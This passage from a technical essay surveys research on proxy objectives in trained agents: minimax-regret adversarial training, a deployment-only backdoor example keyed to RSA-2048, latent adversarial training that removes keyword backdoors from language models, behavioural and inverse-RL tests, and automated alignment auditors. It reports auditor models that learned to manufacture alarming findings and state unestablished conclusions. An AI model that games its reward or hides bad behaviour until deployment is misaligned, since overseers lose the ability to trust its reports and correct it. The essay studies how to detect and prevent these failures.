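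All of this is evidence about behaviour. A model could give truthful answers because it aims at truthfulness, because it has learned what graders like, or because it has many separate habits of careful wording. Højmark and colleagues cite the coin agent as a famous case of right outputs for wrong reasons, and the trait-trained model could be a less obvious one. Evidence from real user traffic only partly addresses this, because a reward-seeker might treat any conversation as one that could be graded. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing a model's beliefs about its grader would be more informative. If the trait-trained model learned that its grader rewarded confident falsehoods and still answered truthfully, it would be much less likely that it was trying to please the grader. Even then, the model might be following a rule without any internal search.

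It is also unclear how widely the behavioural result holds. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate it with open models, without access to the details of OpenAI's data and training environments. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's small open-weight model. After 100 training steps, it improved on trait conversations in new domains and on alignment benchmarks, and it resisted harmful persona prompts better. The effects were much weaker in other models they tried, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

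Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models had less room to improve. The second explanation is plausible, since Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait scores had already risen substantially from o3 to GPT-5.5 without this training. Testing the models on harder conversations would help tell the two explanations apart. If the models scored low on these and training still did not raise their scores, a lack of room to improve could not be the reason.

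## Training environments chosen by an adversary

Random variation exposes a proxy only when it happens to produce a situation where the proxy and the goal lead to different behaviour. An adversary, a program that searches for situations in which the current model does badly, can add such situations to training much more often. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues suggested that sampling environments adversarially from a very wide range might overcome pseudo-alignment. For this to work, every objective that training would reach more easily than the true one would have to conflict with it in some situation where following the wrong objective lowers the model's score.

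### Whether a billion rivals need a billion environments

Hubinger and colleagues expected that separating a complicated true objective from all the easier-to-reach alternatives would be very difficult, though not impossible. If shorter objectives are easier to reach, a 30-bit objective has $2^{30} - 1$ easier alternatives, or about a billion, and each extra bit doubles that number. They concluded that the difficulty grows exponentially with the complexity of the true objective.

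The number of rivals does grow exponentially, but the number of environments needn't, because one environment can rule out many rivals at once. In the four-property example, a single extra maze halved the number of surviving rules. Suppose that training draws environments at random, and that each one has a chance $q$ of exposing any given rival. After $m$ environments, the expected number of rivals that still have a perfect score is about

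$$2^{30}(1-q)^m$$

The table shows how many environments bring this number below 0.01, at which point the chance that any rival survives is under 1%.

| Chance that an environment exposes a given rival | Environments for a 30-bit objective | Environments for a 60-bit objective |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37 | 67 |
| 1% | 2,528 | 4,597 |
| One in a million | 25.4 million | 46.2 million |

The 60-bit objective has a billion times as many rivals but needs less than twice as many environments. The task is hard because the rivals rarely fail, and an adversary can help by raising $q$, choosing environments where they fail more often.

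*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) gives a similar result in learning theory for a learner that has to produce valid text in an unknown language. If the language comes from a finite list, the learner can limit its total mistakes to the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, which is about 30 for a billion candidates. For an infinite list, the bound for the $i$-th language grows with $\log i$. If the list is ordered from short descriptions to long ones, the bound therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the language's description. But these bounds assume a learner designed to make good use of its mistakes, which gradient descent may not do.

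The exponential argument still applies to rivals that each fail in a different situation. With 30-bit patterns, there are about a billion rules of the form "reach the door unless the floor shows pattern X", and a maze with one pattern on the floor exposes only one of them. However, each of these rules has a longer description than "reach the door", so they weren't among the shorter rivals. They matter mainly if something other than simplicity favours them, as in deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it thinks it is in training.

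### Relaxed adversarial training

Some situations are too hard for an adversary to construct. RSA-2048 is a very large number known to be the product of two primes, which nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contained those primes. The model could check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. Somebody might publish the factors after deployment, and the model could then behave badly.

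Paul Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier, and Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The adversary only has to describe a situation, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. The training penalty is roughly the largest product that any description $\alpha$ gives:

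$$\max_\alpha \; P(\alpha \text{ holds in deployment}) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

If a situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model would misbehave in it 90% of the time, the penalty is the product, 0.009. "Acceptable" is a weaker requirement than "good", so an honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does doing nothing interesting.

The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so the second probability has to come from examining the model's internals. Hubinger concluded that the approach has little chance of working without suitable transparency tools. He thinks the most critical condition is that some competitive model is transparent enough for an overseer to be confident in it.

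A clean training record is a poor substitute. Suppose a model misbehaves at random with some fixed probability, and every probability is equally likely beforehand. After $m$ acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step among $n$ in deployment is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

A million training steps without a failure therefore still leave a 50% chance of a failure in the next million. Even this estimate assumes that deployment resembles training, an assumption that fails when pursuing the proxy no longer achieves the goal.

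The closest practical method is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations instead of its input. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes it as finding the disturbance that most increases the model's loss, then training the model to give the correct output despite it. The disturbance can stand in for an input that the developers don't know how to write.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five language models with backdoors that gave harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared. The researchers treated the keywords as unknown. Their method largely removed the backdoor from all five models, and they found no substantial evidence of damage when the keyword was absent. Ordinary adversarial training had often failed in earlier work on a similar problem. However, the researchers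 used examples of harmful text, so they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour looked like, which developers worried about an unknown proxy may not know.

Newer versions depend less on such examples. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that fixed harmful targets produce failures that are too similar, and generates varied disturbances without such targets. *Latent Personality Alignment* trains on 66 statements about general traits and never mentions harms. Both aim to prevent harmful answers, and neither shows that the method can remove a proxy objective. A disturbance may also put the network into a state that no real input could cause. Christiano's proposal requires that acceptable behaviour be fairly easy for the model in every situation the adversary may describe, and this might not hold under arbitrary disturbances.

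### Regret as the adversary's target

For reinforcement learning agents, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues made the 2019 idea precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call each possible configuration of the environment a level. Their main example is a version of the cheese maze, with going to the top left corner as the proxy. They classify levels as follows, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

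- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. With the cheese elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which satisfies the proxy and earns nothing.

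The adversary looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$, this is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when the adversary picks the worst mix of levels for it.

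An adversary that minimised the agent's return would be much less useful, because it could wall off the cheese. Every policy earns zero in such a level, so the agent learns nothing from it. Regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose the level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a return-minimising adversary, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

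### The two theorems

Training rarely finds the best policy, so both theorems allow a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment.

The theorem about ordinary training shows that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return there. The policy constructed in the proof follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, and any proxy-optimal policy in every other level. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

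The theorem about minimax regret shows that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever mix of levels deployment contains. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mix of levels.

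Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C = 0.8$.

| Training objective | Largest shortfall training tolerates | What the theorem says about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Best average return | 0.02 on average | Some permitted policy pursues the proxy and loses more than $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ |
| Minimax regret | 0.02 on the worst mix of levels | Every permitted policy loses at most 0.02 |

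The proxy policy loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance. The theorem shows only that ordinary training could settle on this policy. How likely that is depends on inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

The comparison also makes minimax regret look easier to achieve than it is. Limiting the shortfall to 0.02 in the worst case is much stricter than limiting it to 0.02 on average, since the agent has to do nearly as well as possible in every level. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy, so the guarantee covers unanticipated proxies as well as every failure caused by a lack of skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix of levels is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

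A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee, because any shortfall from the maximum regret adds to the bound. If the adversary always finds levels with regret within 0.1 of the maximum, the bound in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.12.

Hidden information can make the problem worse. Suppose some levels hide the cheese under one of two lids and the mouse can lift only one. No policy can then get its worst-case regret below 0.5. If the mouse pursues the proxy in other levels at a regret of 0.4, the adversary has no reason to switch to those levels, so training gives the mouse no incentive to improve in them. The general bound adds the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective to keep reducing regret in other levels once regret in the worst ones has reached its minimum.

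### How the adversary finds levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, which keep a store of 4,096 levels. They work as follows:

1. In some rounds, the program generates new levels at random from the same mix as domain randomisation. It runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates its regret.
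2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and discards the rest.
3. In other rounds, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. It runs the agent in them, updates the agent's weights with proximal policy optimisation, and revises the regret estimates.
4. ACCEL then makes twelve small random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It estimates the regret of the new levels and stores them if it is high enough.

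The method uses the usual update and makes only the choice of levels adversarial. The extra runs to estimate regret roughly doubled the computing time, from about 40 to 80 minutes in the simpler mazes.

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate takes the highest return the agent has ever had in that level and subtracts its latest average return there. For comparison, the researchers also used an "oracle" estimate, which takes the best possible return from a graph algorithm that solves each maze.

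### Results in the mazes

The researchers used three kinds of maze, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese was in the corner in non-distinguishing levels. In the second, the cheese was on a dish, and reaching the dish was the proxy. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in non-distinguishing levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

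| Maze | Distinguishing levels needed by domain randomisation | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some worked below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked with the oracle estimate, but did worse than domain randomisation with the practical one |

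The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was the most robust combination, and it remained robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust overall. The regret-based methods worked by training on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the underlying mix.

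Training for longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing proxy-seekers after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation produced less robust agents than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million.

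In another test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only in a region surrounding the corner. Agents trained by domain randomisation did poorly in the full maze whatever the region's size. Regret-based training sometimes taught agents to find cheese anywhere in the maze, which suggests that an adversary can correct an agent's goal even for situations the adversary has no access to.

The wrong goal still persisted in several cases. Every regret-based method except the best combination failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. When the underlying mix contained no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any, the adversary had none to find. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese solved this problem. When the researchers tested individual agents with the cheese in 122 places, some agents also failed to collect it in particular places.

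The dish experiments favoured the proxy unusually strongly, because the agent's input contained six copies of the map showing the dish and only one of the map showing the cheese. With a single copy of each, all the methods were somewhat robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Adding copies of the dish map made agents trained with domain randomisation much more likely to pursue the proxy, but had little effect on those trained with regret-based methods. The networks had no memory and the experiments measured only the agents' behaviour, so all these results concern behavioural objectives. The theorems would apply equally to an agent that searches.

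### Regret that an adversary cannot see

The failure in the keys-and-chests maze came from the way regret was estimated in practice. With ten keys but only three chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its best return so far on a level can be far below what is possible. Suppose the best route through a level earns 2.9, the agent usually earns 1.5, and its luckiest run earned 1.6. The adversary estimates a regret of 0.1 instead of the true 1.4, and may well discard the level. This problem affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL's greater freedom let the bad estimates distort its choice of levels more.

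Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied a related problem concerning the agent's skill. In a few of their random mazes, a locked door blocks the only route, so the agent has to find a key first. The agent most needs to practise these levels, but the usual estimates of regret tend to miss them. Their replacement compares the result of a run with the highest value the agent's critic predicted at any point during it, so a level scores high if the critic predicted a good result that the agent then failed to achieve. They also trained a generator that builds each level as the agent explores it, which gives the generator earlier feedback. Together, the two changes outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments, where random generation seldom produces a useful level.

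This estimate might work well for exposing proxies, because a critic that has learned to value the corner would predict a reward there and the mouse would get nothing. But an over-optimistic critic also gives high scores to unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score of any level the agent has never solved to zero. A mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a level with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary would discard the levels that could correct the mouse's behaviour.

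The same weakness affects other ways of choosing levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, usually calculated as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time and zero when it never succeeds. The practical estimate used in the cheese experiments is also zero if the agent has never reached the cheese in that level. An older method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' returns, but this difference is small if both have learned the same proxy.

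Adversaries that developers can build without solving the task themselves work best when the agent follows its proxy imperfectly. This limitation may matter less early in training, when an agent still wanders and sometimes finds the cheese by accident. That is a reason to start adversarial training before a proxy is well established, although none of these experiments compared early and late starts.

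### Levels and rewards the guarantee assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, even if developers don't know the proxy. This assumption is reasonable for a maze in a simulator, but it fails for the RSA-2048 trigger. It may also fail for situations such as a model having real control over a company's finances, which developers can imitate, but perhaps not convincingly. If the adversary can't reach any distinguishing level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other methods, such as training an agent to ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

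The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, which are often the unusual cases where a reward function is most likely to be wrong. An adversary could make such an error worse. Suppose that in one maze in 10,000, a bug gives the mouse 100 points for standing against a certain wall. A mouse that fetches the cheese has very high regret in that maze, so the adversary will keep choosing it until the mouse learns to exploit the bug. With random levels, the mouse might never have found the bug. Regret-based training therefore makes it more important that the reward is right in every level, and turns some of the inner alignment problem back into an outer alignment problem.

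Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that as AI becomes more capable, adversaries will too, and will find or create rare high-regret situations more reliably. But regret-based training, like other varied training, improves the agent's skill along with its goals. If the adversary missed a few situations, the agent would pursue the wrong goal in them very competently.

Even a small regret may not be safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that comparing an agent's return with the best possible return can't distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a harmful one, and proposes comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for the destruction of everything people value to 1 for the best achievable future, and leaving the world alone scores 0.99. A policy with a regret of 0.02 satisfies the bound in the worked example, but it scores 0.98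 and so does more harm than good.

### Adversaries for language models

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applied minimax regret to language models. Its method, eva, alternates between a creator of prompts and a solver that answers them. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The estimated regret is the gap between the best score and the average, or between the best and the worst in some versions. The creator picks prompts with large gaps, writes variations on them and adds these to the training data. This raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

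These are gains in performance, and Ye and colleagues didn't test for proxy goals. Their method treats the reward model as correct and fixed, so if the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the creator will favour prompts where length makes a difference to the score. The method also can't detect a proxy that every answer follows. If the right answer to a question is B, the small Qwen model that had learned to choose A will usually give A in every sample, so all its answers will get the same score. The gap is then zero, and the creator will skip a question that could have corrected the model.

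Developers can now generate whole environments for training language models. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Agent World Model, which uses language models to build environments with databases, tools and success criteria, and ZeroGUI, which generates tasks for a computer interface and estimates rewards from screenshots. Such systems widen the range of levels an adversary could search. But a reward estimated from screenshots might be wrong when the screen looks right and the task has not been done correctly, and a regret-seeking adversary would tend to select those cases.

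Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, look for the worst case closer to the existing data. They give more weight to the adversarial examples that a model handles worst, within a set distance of the training distribution. This made attacks on several models succeed substantially less often, with similar compute to earlier methods. But if no example in the data distinguishes a proxy from the goal, reweighting the examples can't help, much as PLR can't replay a level it has never generated.

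Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of unseen regret. A correct answer earns full marks, so developers know the best possible score even if the model has never reached it, and the regret is one minus the success rate. A test using the multiple-choice questions would be easy to run. Researchers could shuffle the options in one training question in 1,000, select questions by this exact regret, and see whether the model stops defaulting to A sooner than it does under random selection.

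## Behavioural tests for a proxy objective

Developers can use distinguishing environments to test a trained agent as well as to train one. During a test they leave the weights unchanged and record what the agent does where its possible objectives call for different behaviour. The procedure has four steps, illustrated here with a mouse that trained with the cheese always in the top right corner:

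1. List objectives that would have earned a high score in training. The mouse might seek the cheese, the top right corner, or the particular square where the cheese used to be.
2. Build environments in which these objectives lead to different behaviour. If the developers extend the maze upwards and to the right and put the cheese in the bottom left, each objective leads to a different square.
3. Check that the agent's abilities survive the change. If the mouse wanders aimlessly even when the cheese is in the corner of the larger maze, the maze is probably too hard for it, and its failure to find cheese elsewhere reveals little about its objective.
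4. Run many episodes and work out which objective fits the behaviour best.

The third step is needed because goal misgeneralisation requires competence. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also includes this condition.

Brown and Young followed much the same procedure with their maze agents. They also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, which gives a measure of competence. The scores they gave to objects make it possible to test whether an agent's choices fit any consistent set of preferences. If $s$ is an object's score, their model sets

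$$P(\text{agent prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If an agent picks crosses over rings 73% of the time and rings over diamonds 73% of the time, the model predicts that the agent will pick crosses over diamonds about 88% of the time. A result far from 88% would suggest that no single ranking explains the agent's behaviour. The agents mostly passed this test, even though nothing in their training required consistent choices between two objects.

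### The agent-or-device test

An agent that earns a low reward in a new environment may be pursuing a different goal, or it may have stopped pursuing any goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). They compare how probable the observed behaviour would be if the system were a "device", which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, with how probable it would be if the system were an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal.

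Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what the system observed and did. Each description is an average over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ runs over possible goals and $d$ over possible rules, and $\eta$ gives their prior weights. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

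$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the new environment, its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. The same calculation shows which goal fits best, because each goal's updated weight is proportional to $p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$.

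To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action for its goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and they average over all values of $\epsilon$. If there are $A$ possible actions, exactly one is best at each of $T$ steps, and the system takes it $T^+$ times, then

$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}} \left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-T^+}$$

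Their devices react only to the last move and to whatever is directly ahead. If a device meets a context $c$ (a combination of these two things) $T_c$ times and takes action $i$ on $T_{c,i}$ of them, averaging over all such devices gives

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \prod_c \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c + A - 1)!}$$

In an invented example, the cheese is at the bottom of a maze and the mouse makes ten moves towards the top right corner, each the only optimal move for getting there. The candidate goals are the four corners. If the goal is the top right corner, the moves have a probability of 1/11. That goal has a prior weight of 1/4, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ is about 1/44. The other corners add almost nothing if the route leads away from them. The table gives the calculation for devices.

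| Directly ahead | Last move | What the mouse did next | Factor in $p_{\text{dev}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open square | Up | Up twice, right twice | 1/210 |
| Open square | Right | Right twice, up twice | 1/210 |
| Wall | Up | Right once | 1/4 |
| Wall | Right | Up once | 1/4 |

Multiplying the factors gives 1/705,600, so the agent description is about 16,000 times more probable. The mouse sometimes turned and sometimes went straight on in situations that are identical under the device description, and a goal explains the difference. Repetitive behaviour favours the device description, which was hundreds of millions of times more probable when Orseau and colleagues had a system run in circles for 25 steps.

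Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20-by-20 grid world, using scripted trajectories instead of trained networks. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $P(\text{agent})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy goes there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
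| New starting point, policy moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separated the competent policies from the incompetent one, and the reward then separated the policy in the second row from the one in the last. The third policy hardly qualifies as a device either. Fifty completely random moves would score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$, so the device description did no better than chance.

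Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends heavily on which agents and devices the tester allows. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trajectories, a system headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When they allowed agents to change goals, the agent description scored 30.3 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. Without goal changes, the agent description scored 92.1, and the same system would have counted as a device. Langosco and colleagues add that it is hard to choose a useful prior over objectives and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

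The word "agent" here also doesn't imply an internal search. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well without tree search, and that "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights. A high $P(\text{agent})$ is therefore evidence for a behavioural objective, and a mesa-objective is only one possible explanation for that behavioural objective.

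### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, is a general approach to the last step of the procedure. A perfect version would recover the behavioural objective by definition, so the question is how closely a real version can approximate that objective.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two obstacles to inferring a reward function from behaviour. First, some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to each changes no decision, so this ambiguity is mostly harmless. Second, two reward functions may differ in substance, but the agent may never have to choose between the things they reward. For example, an agent that always takes a shortest path to square $x$ may value only $x$, or it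 may also value square $y$ a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen the path. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by building walls that make $x$ much further away than $y$.

If the experimenter can choose exactly where every action leads, Amin and Singh prove that surprisingly few experiments are enough:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two states, and do this for many pairs at once. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
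2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds by binary search until the agent is indifferent.

For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 rounds of gambles. Real testers have less control. In 10-by-10 grids where the experimenter could only add walls, the best single-maze method's estimate of the reward was still off by more than 5 points out of 10 for some square. A training environment where the cheese never moves has the same defect as a single maze, because an agent seeking the cheese and an agent seeking its location behave the same way there.

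The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and describe behaviour using a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy: $p(R) = \pi$. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The agent that runs past the coin might value going right and plan well. It might value the coin but plan as if coins were always at the end of the level. It might even dislike going right and always choose the option it values least.

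When suitably specified, these explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so further tests cannot distinguish them. Preferring simple explanations does not help much either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner barely lengthens the description, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one. They were writing about human preferences, but the basic theorem applies to any policy.

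A tester who only wants to know whether the agent will ignore coins hardly needs to know whether it values coins but detects them poorly, or values going right. The distinction matters more for repairing the agent, because better coin detection would help only if the agent values coins. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs some evidence or assumption about how the agent plans. For a neural network, that evidence could come from its internals.

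*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the assumed planner is somewhat wrong, as it always will be in practice. Most methods assume optimal behaviour with some random noise, which could mislead in cases like the chess network Leela. Leela rejected winning sacrifices even though its own estimate of who would win favoured them. A method that assumed near-optimal play would probably infer from those rejections that Leela values caution.

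Researchers have begun using these methods to audit language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to track uncertainty about the inferred reward, and checks the result by training a model on it. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a model's implicit objective as a separate reward network, then searches that network for features linked to reward hacking. Both methods rely on the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish between objectives that fit those outputs equally well.

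### Asking for help

Some researchers have tried to avoid needing a list of proxies by having the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and hand over to a supervisor. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on CoinRun agents that had learned to run right. The supervisor was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second chose its next action.

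In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This worked better than never asking, but the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. Meeting a coin in the middle of a level did not make it unsure, presumably because the coin did not affect its plan to go right. In another set, a separate detector compared each observation with those from training. These methods did better than the first set, but none clearly beat asking at random moments, which at least brought in the supervisor early.

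To find out what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. A controller that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received only the agent's internal activations asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, in which case no method based on its internal state could notice that the coin had moved. (Langosco and colleagues' agents were slightly attracted to visible coins, so this may vary between agents.)

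*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments and let the agent take back control as well as give it up. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. Most of these environments test whether an agent can cope with harder or unfamiliar tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about wrong goals. But the CoinRun study already suggests that uncertainty has a basic flaw as a warning sign, because an agent can be quite certain how to pursue a proxy.

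### Automated audits of language models

A language model can face far too many situations for people to test by hand, so developers increasingly use other models as auditors. In Petri, an open-source system from 2025, an auditor model holds long conversations with a target model across many scenarios and looks for worrying behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an auditor at Anthropic. They planted a hidden behaviour in each target model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, so they knew what the auditor was supposed to find.

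Rosu and Wang's first two reward functions failed. One rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, and the other for a correct verdict on the hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and filled half of each training batch with targets that had nothing planted in them.

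| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, a stronger model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for calibration on false positives, so it rarely flagged a harmless target. During training, it switched from pressing the target for a confession to running controlled experiments, in which it varied the wording and the scenario to see how the target's responses changed. This method is close to building distinguishing environments, and it is the most promising part of the result for finding proxies.

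The planted behaviours resemble learned proxies only loosely. A target with a planted behaviour has received an instruction in words, which the judge knows. A learned proxy develops because it earned a high score, and it may have no short description. The small Qwen model that learned to choose option A had no instruction to reveal, and a test where A was always correct would not have revealed the habit. An auditor could easily have exposed it by moving the correct answer, but only if it tried that.

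Planted behaviours may be harder to find than ordinary proxies in one respect, since a model with an ordinary proxy has no reason to hide it. The trained auditor's skill did carry over to the fine-tuned models in the AuditBench collection, but results also depend on how a behaviour was taught. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that behaviours taught through demonstrations were harder to detect than those taught through synthetic documents. A score on planted behaviours is therefore a poor estimate of how many learned proxies an auditor would catch. A better benchmark would use models that had picked up a proxy from a correct reward, together with copies trained in environments that ruled the proxy out.

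### Proxies and situations that testers miss

A single clear failure can show that an agent has the wrong goal, but passing a test rules out only the objectives that would have made the agent behave differently in it. Langosco and colleagues accept that objectives they had not considered could also explain their agents' behaviour. Their experiments can still show that something went wrong, but this uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that an agent is safe.

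The number of pairs to test grows quickly as features are added. Brown and Young's 24 objects gave 276 pairs. If each object could also be large or small, there would be 48 objects and 1,128 pairs, and each further two-valued feature would roughly quadruple the number of pairs again. All of these tests would still take place in small mazes. An agent might prefer crosses in every one of them but behave differently when a cross is far away, or when reaching it has a side effect that the mazes don't include.

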